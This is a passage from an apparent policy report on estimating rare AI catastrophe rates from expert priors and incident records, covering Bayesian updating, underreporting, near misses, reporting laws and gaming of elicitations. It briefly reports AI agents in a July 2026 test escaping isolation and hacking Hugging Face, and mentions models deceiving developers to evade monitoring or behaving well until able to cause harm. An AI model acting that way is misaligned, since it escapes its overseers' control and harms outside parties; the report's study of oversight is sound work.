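| Mean, α/β | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 95% quantile | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Mode after one melt | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Mean after one melt | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 2,300 |

The mode, or most likely value, is about eight times lower in the first column than in the second, but the mean is only 42% lower. This is because the mode depends on α − 1, which fell from 1 to 0.12, while the mean depends on α, which fell from 2 to 1.12. By coincidence, the lower mode was very close to the Reactor Safety Study's own figure, so the analysis seemed to confirm the study, even though it was based on the assumption that the study was probably ten times too optimistic.

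In *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that their prior had given too much weight to very low rates, and that they should have published several posteriors and checked each value against their earlier statements. But they pointed out that the mean and the 95% quantile had changed little. They added that Rasmussen had quoted only the 95% quantile and had warned that other analysts might judge differently. This is a fair defence of Rasmussen. A regulator weighing the chance of a core melt needs the mean, which was wrong by less than a factor of two. Someone who relied on the mode would have been misled, and would have had to raise it ninefold after one melt.

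The last two rows of the table count Three Mile Island as one core melt and ignore the extra month of exposure. Adding one melt nearly doubles Apostolakis and Mosleh's mean and raises the other mean by half. Apostolakis and Mosleh objected to this kind of calculation in their 1979 reply. They wrote that it would be inappropriate to treat the accident as "just another statistical point" and that an analyst would do better to ask the experts for their new beliefs.

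An accident is a good reason to ask the experts again, because it reveals how the technology fails, and adding one to α uses none of that information. However, experts who have just watched an accident may overreact, and those who had called the technology safe may explain the accident away. Their new beliefs will also already include the accident, so adding one to α as well would count it twice. A regulator can do both calculations separately, one with the update that everyone accepted in advance and one with a new elicitation, and then require the experts to explain any gap between the results.

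### Using only what the experts said

Apostolakis and Mosleh had reasons for the mean and 99% quantile of their prior, but the rest of it came from the curve they chose. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a curve. The assessor elicits one or two statements, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the regulator's question. Researchers developed the method for software in nuclear plants, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars. Unlike the failures this report covers, fatal accidents involving self-driving cars have been observed.

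Suppose a panel is 90% confident that the rate of AI catastrophe is no higher than 1 in 10,000 per model-year and will say nothing more. The regulator wants to be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000. If there have been no catastrophes, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the least favourable place it can go. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the rate is too high to be acceptable but as hard as possible to tell apart from an acceptable one. After T clean model-years,

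confidence = 0.9e^(−0.0001T) / (0.9e^(−0.0001T) + 0.1e^(−0.001T))

This reaches 95% after 830 model-years, whereas the 3/T rule, which ignores the experts, would need 3,000. Zhao and colleagues consider how many fatality-free miles it would take to show that a self-driving car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Standard statistics requires 275 million for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million, but one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The method uses pessimistic assumptions only where the experts gave no judgment. It uses their 90% unadjusted, so if they were overconfident, the resulting confidence will be too high.

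It also prevents anyone from drawing conclusions that the experts' statement doesn't support. In the AI example, no number of years without an incident could support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the panel gave no reason to prefer lower rates to that one.

If a catastrophe came at the end of the 830 model-years, confidence that the rate is acceptable would fall from 95% to about 0.002%, assuming the panel had set the lowest possible rate at 1 in a billion. The method needs such a limit. After a catastrophe, the worst prior puts the 90% at this limit instead of at 1 in 10,000, because a system that safe would be the least likely to have had one. Regaining 95% confidence would take a total of about 14,600 model-years with no second catastrophe, or about 7,700 if the lowest possible rate were 1 in a million. A regulator using this method should therefore ask for evidence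 for the lower limit, even though it has no effect on the answer until a catastrophe occurs.

Which prior is worst depends on the question. Suppose there have been 100 model-years without an incident and the regulator wants the mean rate. The prior that was worst for the first question gives 1 in 5,500. Another prior consistent with the same statement, with its 10% probability at a rate of about 1 in 100, gives 1 in 2,000. An assessor who reused the first prior would be too optimistic while believing the estimate was cautious, an error that Zhao and colleagues warn about.

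Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to experts who give probabilities for several ranges of the rate. As the ranges become narrower and more numerous, the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. The extended method suits the quantiles collected for Cooke's classical model. Ann, for example, gave 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. If the analyst spreads her probability evenly within each interval on a logarithmic scale, as before, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 model-years is 12%. If the analyst instead puts the probability at the top of each interval, the chance is 34%. Both answers are consistent with Ann's quantiles, so publishing them together would show how much the result depends on the analyst's assumption about where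 the probability lies within each interval.

### How a clean record can lower confidence

These calculations assume that each model-year is an independent test, which is false when copies of one model share a flaw. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor express some doubt about independence and then look for the worst-case prior. They found that as failure-free runs accumulate, confidence rises at first and then starts to fall.

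This simplified example shows why. An assessor considers three possibilities:

- The rate is 1 in 10,000 per model-year and the years are independent (85%).
- The rate is just above 1 in 1,000 and the years are independent (10%).
- The rate is just above 1 in 1,000, but the years are perfectly correlated, so one clean year guarantees that the whole run will be clean (5%).

| Clean model-years | Confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 |
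|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 20,000 | 70% |
| 30,000 | 46% |

At first, the clean record mainly counts against the second possibility. But we would expect even the safe system in the first possibility to fail twice in 20,000 model-years, so the third possibility better explains a clean run of that length. The tests might have been too easy, or whoever checked the results might have missed the failures.

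Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system might be completely free of faults, because the absence of faults would explain a failure-free run of any length. Salako and Zhao think that some simple nuclear protection software may be fault-free, but that isn't plausible for a large AI model. Salako and Zhao also found that a few failures can help in the long run because they rule out perfect correlation, although each one greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

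The fall depends on the pessimistic prior. A real expert would probably give some probability to rates far below 1 in 10,000, which would slow the fall. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone who plans to reassure the public by counting model-years without an incident. Showing that the years tested different things, with varied users, tasks and attackers, may raise confidence more than adding more similar years.

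### Mixing rival priors

If a regulator keeps two priors and weights them, the combined prior is a mixture. The analyst updates each prior in the usual way and multiplies its weight by the probability of the observed number of events under that prior. For Gamma(α, β), the probability of no events in T years is (β/(β + T))^α. If α is 1, the probability of n events is the no-event probability times (T/(β + T))ⁿ.

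Suppose the sceptics hold a Gamma(1, 10,000) prior, with a mean of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the worried experts hold a Gamma(1, 100) prior, with a mean of 1 in 100. The regulator gives the sceptics 90% of the weight.

| Events in the next 20 years | Weight on the worried experts' prior | Mean of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 10% | 1 in 920 |
| None | 8.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| One | 89% | 1 in 68 |
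| Two | 99.8% | 1 in 40 |

Twenty years without a catastrophe hardly change the experts' weights, but a single catastrophe almost reverses them, because the worried experts had given it a probability 70 times higher than the others had.

If a facilitator had instead talked everyone into a compromise of Gamma(1, 1,000), with a mean of 1 in 1,000, the prior would have looked much like the mixture before any data. After one catastrophe in 20 years, however, its mean would be 1 in 510, about an eighth of the mixture's 1 in 68, because the compromise does not preserve the worried experts' opinion, which the catastrophe supports.

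An analyst may also suspect that both camps are wrong. Salako and Muhammad mention a technique from robust statistics called contamination, which leaves a small part of the weight free for any other prior. Suppose the regulator gives 95% of the weight to the sceptics and leaves 5% unassigned. After one catastrophe in 20 years, the most pessimistic prior for that 5% would put the mean at about 1 in 8. This is too extreme to base a decision on, but it shows that even slight doubt about the sceptics could remove most of the reassurance they offer.

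### When to discard the model

Bayes' theorem will produce a posterior from any data, however improbable they were under the prior. The sceptics' Gamma(1, 10,000) gives two catastrophes in 20 years a probability of about 1 in 250,000. If two happened anyway, the posterior mean would be 3 in 10,020, or 1 in 3,340 per year, which is correct arithmetic but an answer nobody should believe. Before the exercise begins, the organisers can calculate the probability of one or two events under each prior, and agree to run a new elicitation instead of an update if the number observed had a probability below, say, 1 in 1,000.

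A catastrophe by a route that nobody had listed is another reason to start again, because it shows that the experts were estimating the wrong things. Two catastrophes with one cause are also a reason to start again. If the same flaw makes two copies of a model fail in the same week, adding two to α treats the failures as independent, so the analyst needs a statistical model that allows for clusters. Salako and Zhao follow a proposal by the statistician David Draper to expand a doubtful model into a more general one that includes the original as a special case. This keeps more of the original work than discarding everything, provided someone can specify the more general model.

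Updating is harder when the technology changes after an accident. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner, argued against estimating the core-damage rate from the overall record. The United States had had one core-damage event, Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years, which gives a mean of 2.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. That estimate applies to today's reactors only if they and the reactor at Three Mile Island are exchangeable, meaning that it makes no difference which one had the accident. Apostolakis said they are not, because the regulator and the industry changed the equipment, the training and the rules after the accident. Engineering models of current plants gave an average of 4.7 per 100,000 reactor-years, less than a fifth of the estimate from the overall record.

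He compared this to the risk of being US president. Four presidents were assassinated in 211 years, a rate of 1.9% a year. That is nearly 50 times a firefighter's risk of dying at work, but nobody would use that figure for a president today. He also imagined an astronaut about to fly a mission after five similar ones, one of which had failed. The failure would have different implications for the next flight depending on whether it happened on the first mission or the most recent.

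The argument has some merit, but it would be dangerous as a general rule. Every serious accident leads to changes, so an industry that could drop accidents from its record after making changes would never have any on it. Consistency also requires dropping the clean years before the accident. About 3,400 of the 3,839 reactor-years came after Three Mile Island. If the changes had achieved nothing and the rate had stayed at 2.6 in 10,000 reactor-years, there would still have been a 41% chance of no core damage in that time. The clean record since the accident is therefore weak evidence that the changes worked, and the case for the lower figure depends almost entirely on the engineering models.

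AI developers replace their models far more often than utilities rebuild reactors, so this problem will come up even without an accident. Conservative Bayesian inference offers a partial answer. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an earlier version of the car has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is at least as safe. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the assessor had good evidence for the old version's design but has only a comparison with it for the new one.

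Whenever a developer releases a new AI model, a regulator could likewise ask the panel how confident they are that it is no more dangerous than the last one. Unless they are almost certain, most of the old model's incident-free record should not count as evidence about the new one.

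## Allowing for missing, disputed and near-miss reports

A regulator can update a prior only on the incidents it knows about. A core melt would be hard to hide, and power companies log how long each reactor runs. AI regulators, however, will depend largely on reports from developers, who may not notice an incident or may decide that it doesn't meet the legal definition.

### What developers have to report

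California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
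- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

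The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions but a shorter deadline. Its reporting duties take effect in January 2027, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
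| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Individual reports | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |
| First official summary | January 2027 | January 2028 |

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. One death, or serious harm to one person's health, is enough for a "serious incident". Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. European and Californian counts would therefore measure different things.

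California has not yet published a count of the reports it has received. The first required summary listed in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* is due on 1 January 2027. Developers and members of the public can already submit reports confidentially through a state website, but the page that links to it, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no total.

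When the summaries appear, a regulator will not be able to update a prior directly from their totals, because a total of three could mean three catastrophes or three models that deceived their developers. The thresholds also differ from those experts have considered. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage and no deaths could count in California but would fall far short of the $100 billion in LEAP's question.

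The totals will also leave out some serious events. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

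SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), apparently because the law counts an unsupervised cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if it could harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state also requires a report only once harm has resulted. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued the company over the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). California's official count for 2026 could therefore omit an event that the state considered serious enough to take to court.

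A broader bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would probably have included it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines an incident as an event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acts on its own without a user's request. That definition covers near misses, whereas SB 53 covers few near misses other than deception.

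Both states' laws also exclude smaller models and lawful activity by the federal government, so an accident with a military AI system might never be counted. New York's law exempts academic research at its universities as well.

Under both laws, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but developers do not have to disclose how many models were in service or how many hours their agents ran. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists such exposure figures among the data researchers need to turn counts of harm into rates. A regulator could request these figures every quarter, together with the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers already have to submit.

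### Adding a reporting probability

If catastrophes happen at a rate λ and each independently has the same probability r (the reporting probability) of reaching the regulator's count, reports arrive at a rate of rλ. The likelihood of n reports in T years is then proportional to λⁿe^(−rλT). A Gamma(α, β) prior on λ therefore becomes a Gamma(α + n, β + rT) posterior, so T years without a report count as only rT years without a catastrophe.

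The Gamma(0.1, 10) prior from the earlier example has a mean of 0.01 catastrophes per year. With perfect reporting, 20 years without a report lower the mean to 0.0033. If r is 0.3, those years count as only six, and the mean falls to 0.0063. After one report in 20 years, the mean is 0.037 with perfect reporting and 0.069 if r is 0.3. The second figure is higher because the regulator has to allow for unreported catastrophes.

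Even for a catastrophe, r could be as low as 0.3. Everyone would notice a blackout that killed 1,000 people, but investigators might never discover that an AI agent had caused it. For near misses inside a developer's own offices, r could be much lower.

The regulator will not know r, which makes a clean record harder to interpret. Suppose the technology is either dangerous, with a catastrophe every 10 years on average, or safe, with one every 1,000 years. Reporting is either good, with 90% of catastrophes reaching the count, or poor, with 10%. The regulator initially considers all four combinations equally likely.

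| Combination | Before any data | After 20 years with no reports | After 20 years with one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, good reporting | 25% | 5.6% | 61.9% |
| Dangerous, poor reporting | 25% | 27.6% | 34.0% |
| Safe, good reporting | 25% | 33.1% | 3.7% |
| Safe, poor reporting | 25% | 33.7% | 0.4% |

Twenty years without a report lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 50% to 33% and raise the probability that reporting is poor from 50% to 61%. If the regulator had known that reporting was good, the same twenty years would have lowered the probability of danger to 14%. A single report makes danger almost certain and suggests that the reporting system works.

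More years of reports would not fully solve the problem, because the number of reports depends only on the product of r and λ. Reports would average one per century if a catastrophe happened every 10 years and 10% were reported, or if one happened every 100 years and all were reported, so no record of reports, however long, can distinguish the two cases.

A regulator therefore needs separate evidence about r, such as a second list of incidents. Suppose developers report 12 near misses in a year, employees and members of the public report 10, and four incidents are on both lists. Developers reported four of the 10 that other people noticed, so their reporting probability is roughly 40%, and the true total is about 12/0.4, or 30. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent. If conspicuous incidents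 are more likely to be on both, 40% is too high and 30 is too low.

SB 53 creates the necessary lists, because employees of AI companies can report incidents separately as whistleblowers. However, the whistleblower section reproduced by FindLaw, a legal website, also covers smaller models and thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage, so an analyst would first have to remove incidents that developers had no duty to report. Only officials could match the lists, since individual reports are confidential and the public summaries are anonymised.

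### When people disagree about the count

Analysts with the same records can disagree about how many failures occurred and how many opportunities for failure there were. In the reactor-shutdown dispute that Apostolakis and Mosleh cited, the NRC counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while an industry institute, on one reading, counted none in 114,332.

Suppose an analyst began with a Gamma(1, 10,000) prior, which has a mean of 1 failure in 10,000 trials. The NRC's count would change the mean to 1 in 9,000, and the institute's would change it to 1 in 124,000. If the institute had accepted the one failure but kept its own number of trials, the mean would have been 1 in 62,000. The number of trials accounts for a sevenfold difference and the disputed failure for only a twofold one. People who argue about whether an AI incident qualifies should also agree on how to count agent-hours.

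If investigators cannot settle whether an incident was a catastrophe, the analyst can count it as a fraction of an event, as Apostolakis and Mosleh did when they counted a fire as 0.03 of a core melt. With the Gamma(0.1, 10) prior and 20 years of perfect reporting, counting half an event gives a mean of 0.02. This is the average of 0.037, the mean if the incident was a catastrophe, and 0.0033, the mean if it was not. The regulator should see both of those means, because the average alone does not show that they differ by a factor of eleven.

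Sorting thousands of reports leads to similar disagreements. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared public incidents with an expert ranking of security risks by OWASP, a software-security organisation. Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 incidents, and three language models sorted 6,639 of them into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. More than a third were out of scope. When they applied the same categories to 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected, they reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

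Lambros and Wilson corrected the count in each category for two kinds of error. Precision is the share of incidents placed in a category that really belong there, and recall is the share of incidents belonging to a category that the models placed there. Ignoring uncertainty, the corrected count is

true incidents = labelled incidents × precision / recall

The models' precision ranged from 13% to 93%. At 13%, 100 labelled incidents include 13 genuine ones. If recall is 50%, the models missed another 13, so the corrected count is 26. Low precision by itself lowers the count and only low recall raises it, although Lambros and Wilson write at one point that low precision calls for a large upward correction.

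For 16 of the 20 categories, the researchers had no measurement of recall among reports of social harms such as deepfakes. They used a prior for recall with a mean of about 1%, which treats each genuine incident the models found as standing for roughly 100. The prior's 90% range runs from 0.05% to 2.9%, which corresponds to multipliers from 2,000 down to 34. When nobody has measured recall, the corrected count depends mostly on the value assumed for it. Recall also covers only incidents in the collection, so an analyst would have to allow separately for unreported ones.

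The ranking from the corrected counts agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking. Agreement was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) first, but it ranked twelfth by incidents. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers defend against it so actively that few attacks succeed. Experts also gave high ranks to two new threats with almost no recorded incidents. The experts may still be right, because an attack can be dangerous before anyone has recorded a successful one.

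### Using near misses as precursors

Since catastrophes are rare, regulators can also learn from less serious events. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* (Boring, Gertman and colleagues, 2005) describes how the NRC reviews events at nuclear plants for precursors, which would have led to severe core damage if additional failures had occurred. When operating data are too sparse to estimate a component's failure rate, the NRC asks experts. The guideline recommends using at least two experts, preferably three, and reserving elicitation for events that matter to the overall risk.

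The same arithmetic works for AI. If near misses happen μ times a year and each has a probability p of becoming a catastrophe, the rate of catastrophe is μp. Suppose a regulator defines a near miss as an AI agent that escapes from a test environment and reaches an outside system before anyone stops it. Developers report 12 in two years, so μ is 6. A panel puts the median of p at 1 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The median rate of catastrophe is then about 1 in 1,700 per year.

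| | After 2 years and 12 near misses | After 12 years and 72 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range for near misses per year | 3.5 to 9.1 | 4.9 to 7.2 |
| 90% range for p | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Uncertainty in the rate of catastrophe, either way | Factor of 10.5 | Factor of 10.1 |

Ten more years of data make the number of near misses much more certain but hardly improve the final answer, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the experts' range for p. None of the 72 near misses became a catastrophe, which provides some evidence about p, but by the 3/n rule the 95% upper bound is still about 1 in 24, far above anything the panel thought likely. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 near misses without a catastrophe.

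The method still improves on asking experts directly for the rate of catastrophe, because they can examine a real event, list the safeguards that remained and judge how likely each was to fail. For the July 2026 hack, for example, a panel could consider what would have happened if the agents had broken into a hospital network or a power company instead of Hugging Face.

The panel would do better to give each near miss its own probability than to use an average. Suppose it gives 11 of the 12 near misses a 1 in 100,000 chance of having become a catastrophe, and the other a 1 in 100 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.0101 over two years, or about 1 in 200 per year, and nearly 99% of the total comes from the one serious event. The panel should spend most of its time on that event. A regulator who saw only an anonymised total of 12 could not have identified it.

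The product μp also leaves out catastrophes without the kind of warning events the regulator counts, such as one caused by a model that behaves well until it can do great harm. The panel would have to estimate their rate separately and add it to the total.

### Whether more reports mean more danger

The number of reported near misses can increase because AI has become more dangerous, because people use it more or because they report more of what happens. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that an OECD monitor recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and a peak of 844 in early 2024, a 42-fold increase. If the use of AI had grown 20-fold and the share of incidents recorded had doubled, the rate per unit of use would have risen by only about 5%. Without figures for use and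 reporting, we can infer little from the increase about how dangerous each hour of use is.

Comparing minor incidents with serious ones can help show whether a rise in reports comes from better reporting. Serious incidents were probably hard to overlook even when reporting was poor, so better reporting should mainly add minor ones. If both kinds increase in proportion, greater danger or greater use is a more likely explanation. A regulator could make this comparison by counting deaths and large losses separately from other reports.

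Better reporting also changes the meaning of p. Suppose a new law raises the number of near-miss reports from 6 to 60 a year, only because developers start reporting trivial failures. Multiplying 60 by the old probability of 1 in 10,000 would make the risk look ten times higher. If the extra failures could hardly have led to a catastrophe, the average probability should fall to about 1 in 100,000, which leaves the estimated risk unchanged. The regulator therefore needs to ask the experts for a new p whenever the reporting rules change.

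A regulator's behaviour may affect what people report. Cebrian and colleagues simulated an office that receives more reports than it can investigate. When the office handled the highest-priority reports first, it effectively reduced severe risks, especially those identified by experts. But it neglected many problems reported by ordinary users, which could discourage them from reporting again and leave the office with a distorted picture of the risks. The researchers built this feedback into their model, so the simulation shows how the distortion could develop but not how common it is.

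Missing reports also make it hard to judge what share of near misses cause harm. Srivastava and Sah note that public databases favour highly visible incidents, and they propose calculating bounds that widen as the unreported share grows, though they do not calculate any. Suppose, for example, that 5% of reported near misses caused serious harm. The share among all near misses would be below 5% if every unreported one was harmless, and above 5% if every unreported one caused harm.

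| Share of near misses unreported | Lowest possible share causing serious harm | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 24% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90.5% |

These bounds are too wide to be very useful, but one more assumption would narrow them. If harmful near misses are at least as likely to reach the regulator as harmless ones, the true share cannot be above 5%. This assumption is plausible where victims or journalists can see the harm, but less so for harm inside a company, which has the most reason to keep quiet about its worst failures.

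Srivastava and Sah recommend that organisations log failures caught before they take effect, and cite aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example. Regulators could audit such logs. If an auditor found 50 qualifying near misses in a random sample of a developer's logs, and the developer had reported 20 of them, the regulator could estimate r without relying on anyone's willingness to report.

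### Incidents the panel already knows about

If a panel's prior already reflects an incident, an analyst who updates the prior on that incident will count it twice. Suppose a panel would have held a Gamma(0.1, 10) prior at the start of a 20-year period in which one catastrophe occurred. If it instead meets at the end of the period and takes full account of the record, its prior will be Gamma(1.1, 30).

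| What the analyst adds to the panel's prior | Mean rate per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing, which is correct | 0.037 |
| The catastrophe | 0.070 |
| The catastrophe and the 20 years | 0.042 |

Counting only the catastrophe a second time nearly doubles the mean. Counting the years again as well changes the mean much less, but it makes the distribution too narrow, so the next catastrophe would raise the mean by 48% instead of 91%. Double counting can also make a technology look safer than it should. If there had been no catastrophe, counting the same 20 clean years a second time would lower the mean from 0.0033 to 0.002.

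The simplest protection is a cut-off date, as with LEAP, and the organisers should give every expert the same list of incidents up to that date. Asking experts to ignore an incident they have read about is less reliable, because they may not know how much it has influenced them. The analyst can't always subtract the incident from the prior either. If the experts gave the incident less than full weight, their prior might be Gamma(0.8, 30), and subtracting one event would leave α at −0.2, when a gamma distribution requires a positive α.

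Confidential reporting complicates the cut-off. Panel members who work for a developer may know about an incident that the others don't, so only some of the priors would reflect it. The regulator could brief the whole panel, under a duty of confidentiality, on every report received so far. If that is impossible, it could ask each expert to list the incidents they considered, then update each prior separately before pooling them. A late report of an old incident belongs in the update only if the experts did not already know about the incident.

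Adding the totals from California and New York could also count one incident twice, because a developer that operates in both states may have to report the same event to each, and the public summaries will be anonymised. Officials in the two states should match their reports before the regulator uses either total in an update.

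## How elicited priors can be gamed, and the safeguards

A regulator may rely on an elicited prior when deciding whether a company can release a product, so some of the people involved will want it to be high or low. They can influence it without lying, because the people who commission the elicitation, answer the questions, analyse the answers and supply the evidence all make choices that change the result. Many of those choices look reasonable on their own.

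Estimates of the Space Shuttle's safety depended greatly on who made them. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Estimates for the main engines varied similarly.

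| Source of the estimate | Chance of main-engine failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The managers may still have been honest. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, but NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. They argued in 1985 that with a crew on board, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, about 1 in 68, close to the engineers' figure.

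### What the commissioner can choose

Whoever commissions an elicitation usually defines the event, and changing the definition can erase a bad record. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many of the Shuttle's engine blades and then argued that only a complete fracture should count. Feynman noted that no engine had ever failed by that definition. He accepted that inspections might catch the cracks in time, but nobody knew whether they always grew slowly enough for that. An AI regulator could similarly create a clean record after a bad year by raising the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe.

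The commissioner also chooses the panel. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, warn that if experts' views follow those of their employers, the number of experts holding each view may reflect how much money is behind it. In the earlier example, the sceptics' mean rate was 1 in 10,000 per year and the worried experts' was 1 in 100. A panel of nine sceptics and one worried expert has an average of about 1 in 920. Replacing the worried expert with a tenth sceptic lowers it to 1 in 10,000, while replacing a sceptic with a second worried expert raises it to about 1 in 480. The commissioner may also choose the seed questions, and could favour the worried experts by asking about AI progress, which the sceptics in the 2022 tournament underestimated more than the worried experts did.

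In one documented case, the developer itself commissioned the elicitation. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who thought the chance was 1% or 49% would have had to give the same answer. The heading above the question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

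Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never answered the question directly, but the company reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) treated this as a significant error in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think that the company had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use.

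Checking only the high answers lowers an estimate even if every correction is honest. Suppose all 16 people believe the chance is 10%, but eight misread the question, and four of them say 19% while the other four say 1%. The errors cancel and the average is 10%. If the organisers correct only the four high answers, the average falls to 7.75%.

### What an expert can do to the pool

An expert who knows the pooling rule can work out which false answer would move the result most. Suppose nine of ten experts honestly put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000.

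| Tenth expert's answer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 (certain) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the tenth expert answers 1, the arithmetic mean rises a thousandfold, to about 0.1, but the geometric mean rises only to about 0.00025. An answer of 1 in a trillion hardly changes the arithmetic mean but lowers the geometric mean to about 0.000016, less than a sixth of the honest figure. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine said. Someone who wants a high prior therefore has a reason to argue for the arithmetic mean, and someone who wants a low one for the geometric mean.

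One expert cannot move the median in this example. But an honest dissenter who has noticed a danger the others missed cannot move it either, and anyone who fills six of the ten seats controls it completely.

The choice between arithmetic and geometric means prompted much discussion in a study for which the NRC asked experts how often pipes in nuclear plants would break. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, illustrates the difference with five estimates close to 1 in a million and a sixth of 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is 1 in 57,000 and the geometric mean is 1 in 440,000. Brothers supported the study's use of geometric means, partly because most of the outliers were above the rest of the group, and argued that the lower figure would avoid needless costs if the outlier was an anomaly. But the regulator does not know whether the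 outlier is an anomaly. Analysts who defend a rule by pointing to the direction of the outliers can also be suspected of choosing it for its result.

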